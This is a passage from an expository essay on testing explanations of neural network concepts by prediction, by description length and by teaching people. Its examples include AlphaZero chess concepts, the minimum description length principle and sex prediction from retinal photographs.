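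### Predicting the model's answers

A related problem with tests that predict outputs is that the predictor may get the answers right without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how text classifiers would label texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifier had been wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always chose the correct class would score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanation, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

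Explanations added little to what could be guessed from the class names. In one test, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described the concept for dentists with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", another used "scholarship" and "professor", and both scored 0.712. An earlier study had tried to prevent guessing by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" and "Class_2". Poché and colleagues found that the best explanation was then one that only revealed the names and contained nothing about how the classifier works.

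A model's outputs may be easy to guess even when the concept behind them is unfamiliar, although the predictor has less knowledge to draw on. A strong Go player could probably predict many of AlphaGo's moves without the concept behind move 37. A test of an explanation of that concept should therefore use moves that strong players fail to predict without it. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend including more of the classifier's errors.

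### Choosing the predictor

A correct explanation can still score badly if the predictor can't use it. Someone who can't divide will do badly at picking out prime numbers, even with a perfect definition. A language model trained on human text may have the same problem with a concept that no human has written about.

The choice of predictor makes a large difference even with ordinary English labels. Given the same labels for Chen's cleaner excerpts, Jev scored 0.331 and the open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194. Two other open models did no better with the right labels than with shuffled ones. A researcher using only those two might have concluded that the labels were useless.

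The simplest remedy is to write the explanation as a program and let a computer make the predictions. Huang and colleagues also favour formal languages, though their reason is that English labels are vague. For example, the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. But a program that copied the relevant part of the network would predict every activation correctly without explaining anything. Testing prediction alone doesn't penalise length, so the program's size needs a limit too.

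Another remedy is to train a predictor from scratch, without human text. It would learn from many pairs of explanations and activations, then use an explanation of a feature it hadn't seen to predict that feature's activations. This would remove one source of bias towards human concepts, but it would require many correct explanations. If those all described familiar concepts, the training data would reintroduce the bias.

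A trained predictor may also learn patterns in the test instead of how to read explanations. Chen trained a small network on explanations and Neuronpedia excerpts for 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same kind of network trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the cleaner excerpts, the score of the network with explanations fell to 0.193.

Huang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a simple classifier to combine several neurons. They used the F1 score, which combines the two success rates they had measured (64% and 50%) into one number between 0 and 1. With one neuron and no training, GPT-4's labels scored 0.56 and randomly assigned labels scored 0. With sixteen neurons and training, GPT-4's labels scored 0.73 and the random labels scored 0.69. Anyone who trains a predictor should therefore also train one without the explanation,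 and credit the explanation only with the difference between their scores.

### State variables found from video

Prediction can also work without any human judge. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022; a different Chen) gave a neural network videos of moving physical systems. They wanted to find each system's state variables, a minimal set of numbers that describes the system well enough to predict what it will do next.

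*Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary by Kramer, explains a method for finding a system's state variables from video. One network compresses the video frames into a list of numbers and uses it to predict the next frames. An algorithm then uses the distances between neighbouring lists to estimate how many numbers are needed to describe the system. A second network compresses each list to that many numbers, which become the state variables, and a third learns to predict how they change over time. A computer can check the predictions against the real video without anyone knowing what the variables mean.

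One test system was a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists describe it with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. Columbia Engineering (2022), where the team did most of the work, reported that the program estimated 4.7 variables. Two of the four variables it found roughly matched the angles. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. They were still confident that the four variables were valid because the predictions were good.

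The program also estimated 8 variables for an air dancer (the inflatable tube figure outside car dealerships), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. These estimates are uncertain, since Zhang and Lipson (2024) got about 4, 5 and 10 when they reapplied the original method in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*. Their own method gave about 4, 5 and 8.

The double pendulum experiment is good evidence that a set of variables can pass a predictive test without being familiar. It isn't evidence of new physics, because the two angles and two velocities already determine the pendulum's state. The unfamiliar variables must be some complicated function of those four quantities. The experiment produced variables and a network that could calculate them, but no explanation that anyone could read.

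Good predictions are also stronger evidence for the whole set of variables than for any one of them. If the numbers u and v are enough to predict a system, so are u + v and u − v, because anyone who has one pair can calculate the other. Columbia Engineering reported that the program found different variables each time it restarted, but always the same number. Alignment maps have much the same problem, since many ways of dividing up the same information pass the test equally well.

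Zhang and Lipson narrowed the choice by penalising variables that change abruptly. In the original method, the variables for a swinging pendulum often jumped from one moment to the next, and no simple formula connected them to its angle and velocity. The smoother variables did fit such formulas. Smoothness doesn't depend on anyone recognising a variable, but Zhang and Lipson also judged their variables by how much information they shared with the ones physicists use. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a later attempt at the same problem, also measures success by closeness to known answers. This comparison isn't possible for the lava lamp, because physicists have no standard set of variables for it.

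## Testing a concept by how much it shortens a description

A test of prediction has to limit an explanation's length, or a copy of the network would pass. Some researchers go further and use length itself as the test. They consider a concept real to the extent that it lets people or machines describe the data in fewer bits.

### Real patterns

The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett wanted to know whether beliefs are real, and he began with six pictures, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which made five black bars, and random noise changed some of the dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions usually takes fewer, but the noisiest picture has so many exceptions that the rule saves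 nothing.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can be real even if humans have no concept of it. People see the bars in his example because their visual systems detect edges, but the same 900 bits written as hexadecimal digits would look random to them. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that people miss.

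Dennett argues that we can't shorten the description further by calling the pictures A to F and sending one letter, because a system of names has to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, and the names would then be as long as the lists they replace.

Two different patterns can also both be real in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot with a simple rule that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has the right pattern. Which rule is better for each of them depends on how much they lose when they are wrong and how much work the calculation takes.

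### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle fixes those costs by measuring the rule and its errors in the same unit. If D is the data and H is a hypothesis about them, the total length is

L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to recover the data from it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat the first term as the complexity of an explanation and the second as its faithfulness, since it counts the corrections the explanation needs.

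Take a feature that is active on 1% of 100,000 inputs. Listing n yes-or-no values, of which a proportion p are "yes", costs about

n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits, which here is 8,079. Now suppose a rule predicts the feature with an error rate of 0.1%. By the same formula, the corrections cost about 1,141 bits.

| Description | Stating the rule | Corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
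| List of all the values | 0 | 8,079 | 8,079 |
| Rule in a language that needs 500 bits for it | 500 | 1,141 | 1,641 |
| Same rule in a language that needs 9,000 bits for it | 9,000 | 1,141 | 10,141 |

The rule shortens the total description only if stating it takes fewer than 6,938 bits. It takes well under that in the first language and more than that in the second.

This way of scoring deals with two problems that prediction tests had. Always answering "no" is right 99% of the time here, but correcting its errors costs 8,079 bits, so it saves nothing. The label "wolf" for a unit that responds to snow was also right on 99% of the ordinary photographs. On 100,000 such photographs, its corrections would cost another 8,079 bits, while "snow" would need none. The true description would therefore win even if it took thousands of bits more to state. (If wolves and snow always appeared together,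 neither label would need corrections, and the shorter one would win whether or not it was true.)

A rule that shortens the list of a feature's values describes the feature well, but the network may not use that feature. The hypothetical direction that held values left over from random starting numbers would easily pass this test.

Failing the test proves little, since no program can find the shortest description of every set of data. An unfamiliar feature may have a short rule that nobody has found.

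### Choosing between sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder already rewards a rough kind of brevity, because it favours using few features at a time. But a researcher can always reduce the number of active features by lengthening the list of features. At the extreme, the list has a separate feature for every activation in the data and only one feature is active at a time, which makes the autoencoder a look-up table.

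Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid this by imagining that someone has to send the activations to a friend. The sender transmits the feature weights for each activation and, once only, the decoder that turns weights back into activations. With enough data the decoder's share becomes negligible, and each activation costs at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

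bits. L₀ is the number of active features, B the number of bits for each weight, and D the number of features on the list, so log₂ D bits are enough to pick one out. They compared three ways of sending the activations of GPT-2:

| Method | Active features | Features on the list | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all 768 numbers directly | – | – | 5,376 |
| Use an existing sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
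| Give every possible 128-token text its own feature | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 for the last row, apparently because they multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The autoencoder gives the shortest description either way. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because it recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations while the other methods are exact. But the formula also leaves out the decoder, which favors the look-up table, since no computer could store the decoder it needs.

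They then trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The narrow ones learned small fragments of digits, and the very wide ones learned something close to whole digits from the training data. The shortest description came from an autoencoder of intermediate width, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging because the calculation uses no information about strokes. But it is considered a success because people recognise strokes as sensible parts of a digit. The experiment can't show that the shortest description would also pick out good concepts that nobody recognises.

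Description length can also help decide whether to accept a new feature. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are about cooking. An autoencoder could have one feature for each property, or three features: French only, cooking only, and French cooking. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so a penalty on active features favours it. But if the two properties are independent, the three-feature version takes 0.954 bits per text and the two-feature version takes 0.938. If 8% of texts are both French and about cooking, the three-feature version takes only 0.685 bits, so "French cooking" should have its own feature.

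These calculations compare whole lists of features, which is little help in judging a single one. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, make a similar complaint about two-part descriptions in general. Geneticists study stretches of DNA where a certain pair of bases is unusually common. These stretches are a clear pattern, but nobody could reconstruct a genome from them. Suñé and Martínez instead start from how much shorter the description of S becomes when T is already available:

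I(S : T) = K(S) − K(S | T)

The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By one standard, a pattern is real only if ignoring it would lose information about the data. A researcher could apply the same idea to a single feature by deleting it from the list of features used to describe the data, letting the others adjust, and measuring how much longer the description gets.

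### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the length of a proof that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

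The most obvious proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The team measured the length of a proof by its number of operations. Anyone who understands the network should be able to find a shorter proof. By studying the weights, the team found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

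They wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. One relies on the architecture, which guarantees that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix those numbers, so the proof has to check far fewer cases. Shorter proofs also use the finding about attention, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike.

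| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use all of it | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free parameters that the explanation leaves open and that the proof has to fill in by observation.

The guarantee tests the explanation because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The team set the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values would do the most harm. A vague or inaccurate explanation leaves more room for harm, so it gives a weaker guarantee. One shortcut treats a table of attention scores as if it varied in only one way. Some of the 151 networks fit this assumption better than others, and the ones that fit better tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length.

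But assuming the worst case soon gives estimates that are too pessimistic. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. Some of their short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why small errors in a network don't build up, and suggest settling for arguments about typical cases. They also found no good shortcut for the copying step, and their proofs gave no new kind of insight into the networks.

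The method doesn't require the explanation to be familiar, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for scoring explanations from any source. The method does require a formal definition of success. "The largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has formally defined what AlphaGo recognised at move 37. A proof might still set a limit on how often an explanation disagrees with a feature, because a computer can calculate the feature's values.

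### Splitting up the weights

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for short descriptions of a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides the weights into components that add up to the original network, aiming to keep each component simple and to use as few as possible for each input. This method found the known mechanisms in three toy settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the method's memory use, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the approach to small transformers.

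Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have now used a version of it on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation lies along one direction, v, and adds a corresponding amount of another direction, u, to the output.

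For any input, most of the pieces should be unnecessary. During training, an opposing procedure searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage, and the remaining pieces must still reproduce the model's output. Compressing activations can produce tidy features that the network doesn't use, and this training addresses that weakness. It also tests the parts that an explanation leaves out, as Méloux and colleagues recommended for causal tests.

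Bushnaq and colleagues found that two pieces together detect the word "it" followed by a verb like "is". They also used their understanding of other pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. But they ask what kind of description should be short, and they know of no principled way to measure how simple a computation is. They chose their simple matrices partly to save memory, and different building blocks could give a different list of pieces.

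### Why the language matters

The main objection to the whole approach is that the length of a description depends on the language, as the 9,000-bit rule showed. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that prints x. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

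|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for A written in B. Any program in A will run in B if the interpreter comes first, so K_B(x) is at most K_A(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, and calls the constant irrelevant for long enough strings.

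Most concepts anyone would want to state are short, so the constant c can decide the result. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that c can be arbitrarily large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to exploit this by adding to an ordinary language a very short command that runs the long program for a chosen string. The language is still general-purpose, but the string now has a very short description, and anyone could do the same for a favourite concept.

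Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). The 500-bit rule saved 6,438 bits, so it would still succeed if the languages differed by hundreds of bits, but not if they differed by tens of thousands. Whether it succeeds therefore depends on which languages count as reasonable. English has short words for familiar things such as snow, but a program that recognises snow from raw pixels would be very long. By contrast, about 40 characters of Python (320 bits) are enough to check whether the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*.

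Philosophers know the same problem from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", published in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines something as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

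How long a concept's definition is depends on which words the language already has. In English, "grue" has a longer definition than "green", and its definition mentions a time. Goodman showed that this reverses for someone who grew up with "grue" and a second word, "bleen", which applies to things that are examined before t and are blue, or are not examined before t and are green. That person would define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so "green" would be the more complicated word. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares this to a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in command for 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

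Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used successfully in predictions, which he called entrenched. That may be sensible for choosing between "green" and "grue", but it counts against every concept humans lack, because people have never used them to predict anything.

### Making the choice of language matter less

One way round this is to use the model's own building blocks, such as its weights and directions. This replaces what is entrenched in human language with what is entrenched in the network, which suits an auditor who wants to know how one particular model works. However, as with Dennett's pictures, the names must be defined, and the definitions add to the description's length. Fifteen bits are enough to name any of 25,000 features, including the artefacts, so a fair count includes the direction that each name stands for. In GPT-2, each direction is 768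 numbers, or 5,376 bits at the precision Ayonrinde and colleagues used.

The building blocks may also depend on arbitrary design choices. Gauderis and colleagues point out that engineers can often spread the same computation over more layers or fit it into fewer. A concept with a short description in one network's building blocks might need a long one in another's, which is a problem for a doctor who hopes to learn about disease from the concept. Agreement between separately trained networks would help, but testing for it is separate from measuring how much a concept shortens a description.

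Gauderis and colleagues separate the length of a description of a model's parts, which depends only on the model and the chosen code, from the effort of interpreting those parts, which depends on the reader. They show that shortening the description also shortens the whole explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret. Such a code makes sense when the explanation is for people, but it may give an unfamiliar concept a long description partly because the concept is unfamiliar.

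A researcher could also measure the rule in several languages and trust the result only if it saves bits in all of them. This would catch a language that has a command made for one concept. Using a very small language has a similar effect because it has little room for such commands. Suñé and Martínez cite the conclusion that any remaining bias is then negligible. Results are harder to interpret when the languages disagree. A rule that is short in Python but long in English may be a good candidate for a concept humans lack, so requiring it to save bits in English could rule out the concepts the researcher is looking for.

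More data is the best remedy when the choice is between a rule and no rule, because the rule's length stays the same while its savings grow with every input. In the worked example, the rule saves about 0.069 bits per input, so after roughly 130,000 inputs even the 9,000-bit version saves more bits than it takes to state. On a million inputs, the list takes 80,793 bits, and the long rule with its corrections takes 20,408. Researchers can usually run a model on that many inputs, so the awkwardness of a language alone shouldn't prevent a common and accurate concept from passing the test. A feature that is active on one input in ten million would need far more inputs.

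Collecting more data before time t doesn't help separate "green" from "grue", because neither needs corrections. The difference between their lengths stays the same and depends entirely on the language used to describe them. This also affects Dennett's account because, according to the philosopher of science James McAllister, Dennett wanted real patterns to be projectable (fit for predicting new cases) as well as economical.

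*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* accepts that computer science doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, but suggests looking at whole classes of hypotheses instead of single ones. It considers how quickly the number of bits needed to pick out an arbitrary member of a class grows as the cases get larger. A special command can shorten one favourite hypothesis, but not every member of a large class. This favours comparing whole lists of features, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did, over judging one feature by its length. To choose between two rival rules about a single feature, the researcher has to find or make inputs on which they disagree, then compare the length of the corrections each rule needs.

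## Testing a concept by teaching it to people

A short description of a concept can still be useless to people who have to learn from it. Researchers can test this by teaching people who lack the concept and do badly at a task that depends on it, using lessons drawn from a machine. If those people then do well on cases that weren't in the lessons, they must have learned something that applies beyond the examples they saw. Nobody has to recognise the concept beforehand. The test works best when nobody does, because people who already have the concept have little to gain from the lessons.

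Successfully teaching a concept to people would mean more than a good score on many other tests, because an explanation can pass those without anyone understanding it. The word "lack" worked as an instruction for two language models, but a person could learn almost nothing from it, and a program can predict a feature perfectly without anyone understanding the feature. People who have learned a concept can use it without the machine, combine it with other things they know and teach it to someone else.

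### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed teaching as a standard for machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) explains the three levels he distinguished. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner must also state in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner must teach it to a person, who must then do better than someone who studied only the same data. People get better at most tasks with practice, so this comparison is needed to show that the teaching helped.

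Muggleton and colleagues made the standard measurable. Let S be a group of people, E a set of examples and M(E) the rule that a program M learns from those examples. C is the group's average accuracy on new cases after a brief period of study. The program is ultra-strong if

C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)

One study tested whether people could use a rule found by a program that learns explicit logical rules. Participants had to work out a relation in an invented chemistry problem. They couldn't do it from the examples, but they could apply the program's rule correctly once they were given it. So people can easily use some relations that they find hard to discover.

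However, the relation in the chemistry problem had the same structure as "grandparent", which everyone knows. In another experiment, 78 cognitive science students read rules for family relations under the uninformative name "p", then answered seven questions about each. Students who correctly identified "ancestor" averaged 5.8 right answers, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.1. In a pilot study, some students had written down a name for the relation before they answered. Recognising the relation may have helped students understand the rule, or the reverse. Either way, we can't tell from these experiments how well people learn a rule that they can't match to anything familiar.

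### How the AlphaZero study found its concepts

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach chess concepts to people who already knew about as much chess as anyone. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and its search procedure explores how the game might continue. The search selects one line of play (a sequence of moves and replies) and rejects others.

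Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line partly because some concept is more strongly present in it. They ran the positions of both lines through the network. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activation at step t of a rejected one. They looked for the concept vector v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

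The inequalities require the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For a plan that avoids something, they reverse the inequalities. Minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which keeps the concept simple. This is a convex optimisation problem, so computers can solve it reliably. They also added inequalities from rejected lines that branched off later, to make v less likely to mix several concepts.

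Finding such a vector is only weak evidence of a concept. Each layer that Schut and colleagues searched contains 16,384 numbers, and a few lines of play supply far fewer inequalities, so some vector will usually satisfy them even if it represents no concept. They therefore looked for other positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. These positions, which they call prototypes, became the lessons.

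### An earlier AlphaZero as the student

Grandmasters have little time, so Schut and colleagues first tried the lessons on an AI student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but probably lacked the concept. From the versions saved during training, they picked the latest one that chose the same best move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then trained it to match AlphaZero's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

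A proper control group is easy to set up when the student is an AI, because the student can be copied. Schut and colleagues trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less than the one trained on prototypes. For the concepts they plotted, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may simply have improved the students' chess in general, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gain to one concept.

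The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues had already limited their search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. A concept passed if, for every number of directions they tried, the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

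The novelty filter has the advantage that nobody has to judge whether an idea looks new. But it compares AlphaZero with games people have played, and a grandmaster may know an idea and choose not to play it. Only the grandmasters' own attempts could show whether they already had the concepts.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and tried four new puzzles per concept. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or second round. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

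| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 and would make the total 24 of 52.

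All four players improved, and they described some of the ideas as new or "not natural". In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that weakness, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

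The grandmasters in this study had no control group, although the AI students did. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, but they think this is less likely with players who already search for such moves routinely. It would have been better to show another group of grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, then give both groups the same final test.

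The results for single concepts are even less certain. Players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Only one player tried each concept, so a concept that "was not learned" is one on which a single person didn't improve over four puzzles. If a lesson raised a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25% to 50%, the player would still fail to improve on four new puzzles about 34% of the time. If the lesson did nothing and the chance stayed at 25%, the player would appear to improve about 34% of the time. Schut and colleagues point out that overthinking or a harder set of puzzles could also cause a failure.

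Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. The results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of eleven puzzles, and the usual formula can't give a standard error below about 0.32 for such results. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, which is still encouraging but much weaker evidence. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

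The study also leaves open what the concepts are. The players saw only AlphaZero's moves, with no name or description, so if any of them did learn a concept, the explanation that worked was a handful of examples. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions afterwards, such as improving the placement of the pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but warn that these may miss much of the concepts' depth. They also say it isn't clear what makes the positions in one group examples of a single concept for AlphaZero.

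### A strategy that outlasted its machine teachers

Experiments can be larger when the learners don't have to be world champions. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, recruited 1,155 people to play a game of ten moves through a network. Each move gained or lost points. The obvious strategy was to take the largest reward available at each move, which earned at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach moves worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650.

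Brinkmann and colleagues divided the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were machines that had learned the best strategy by practising on many networks. The other populations were all human. From the second generation on, each person chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' average scores but not which were machines. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and then tried the same networks alone. Everyone then played new networks, so memorising a route wouldn't help.

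In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. In nine of them, it survived to the last generation, long after the machines were gone. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of these populations wrote about deliberately accepting losses. Almost nobody did in the populations without machines, except in the last generation of the one that had discovered the strategy.

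This study has a large comparison group and scores people on points rather than on agreement with the machine. People also passed the strategy on to others who had never seen a machine play. The study is therefore better evidence than the chess study that people can learn something general from a machine's behaviour and retain it.

Brinkmann and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar concepts. Anyone who has saved money understands the idea "accept small losses now for bigger gains later." The players had the idea but hadn't thought to apply it to the game. In pilot experiments, the researchers found that people discovered simple strategies without help, but couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long and precise sequences of moves. Their result therefore comes from a game they designed to be hard to solve and easy to teach.

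Go may be a more natural case. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that people's play improved significantly after AlphaGo, and that some changes in opening moves look less alien in light of the game's history. But we can't observe how play would have changed without AlphaGo, so it is harder to say what players learned from it.

### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

The best-known medical example began with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, although eye doctors knew of no clear difference between men's and women's photographs. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in a letter about *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, give the network's area under the curve as 97%, which means that it correctly ranks a man's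 photograph against a woman's 97% of the time.

Dieck and colleagues noted in June 2020 that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* later replicated it with a less accurate network, trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large medical database. This network reached 93% on the same measure. It correctly classified 86.5% of the Biobank test photographs and 78.6% of 252 photographs from a hospital. In the hospital set, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small area that gives the sharpest vision. The researchers concluded that the fovea is probably important to the network's predictions.

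In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita and colleagues, whose work prompted the letter, measured features that people can assess, such as colours around the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), how oval the disc is, and the paths and angles of arteries. A simple statistical model that combined these features identified the patient's sex 77.9% of the time. Much of the information was therefore available to people, at least if they measured the right features and had a computer combine the measurements.

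Delavari and colleagues then taught people the new features, and MindBlog's *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (2023) quotes their results. Before the training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. After learning to look for the features, which their profession had overlooked, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. To find out how much the features themselves contributed, a researcher could compare these doctors with others who had only practised on photographs labelled "male" and "female".

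This test scores answers against the patient's recorded sex, not the network's output, so it gives good evidence that the features are related to sex. It is much weaker evidence that the network uses them. Yamashita's features lie mainly around the optic disc and the arteries, while the later network seems to depend on the fovea. People and networks may use different features to tell men's eyes from women's, and both may be right. To find out whether the network uses the features that the doctors learned, a researcher would still have to alter them in photographs and see whether its answers changed.

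### Learning the answers without the concept

In the chess study, a player could match AlphaZero's moves for the wrong reason. A grandmaster who learned only that AlphaZero often plays quiet moves that look too slow might solve more puzzles without learning the concept used to select them. To test for this, a researcher could add puzzles where AlphaZero rejects the quiet move. A player who had learned the concept should do well on both kinds of puzzle, while one who had learned only to expect quiet moves should fail the added ones.

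Learners' own explanations give some further evidence of whether they have learned a concept. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses and then asked them to explain some of their moves. One group, who had received a machine's explanations, gave 37 answers about positions that they could win in two moves, and only two described the strategy well. Yet 49% of the moves behind the other 35 answers were correct. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, but others may have come from people who had learned what to do without being able to say why. A good written explanation can therefore be evidence that someone has learned a concept, but the lack of one doesn't show that they haven't. Requiring one would also favour concepts that are easy to put into existing words.

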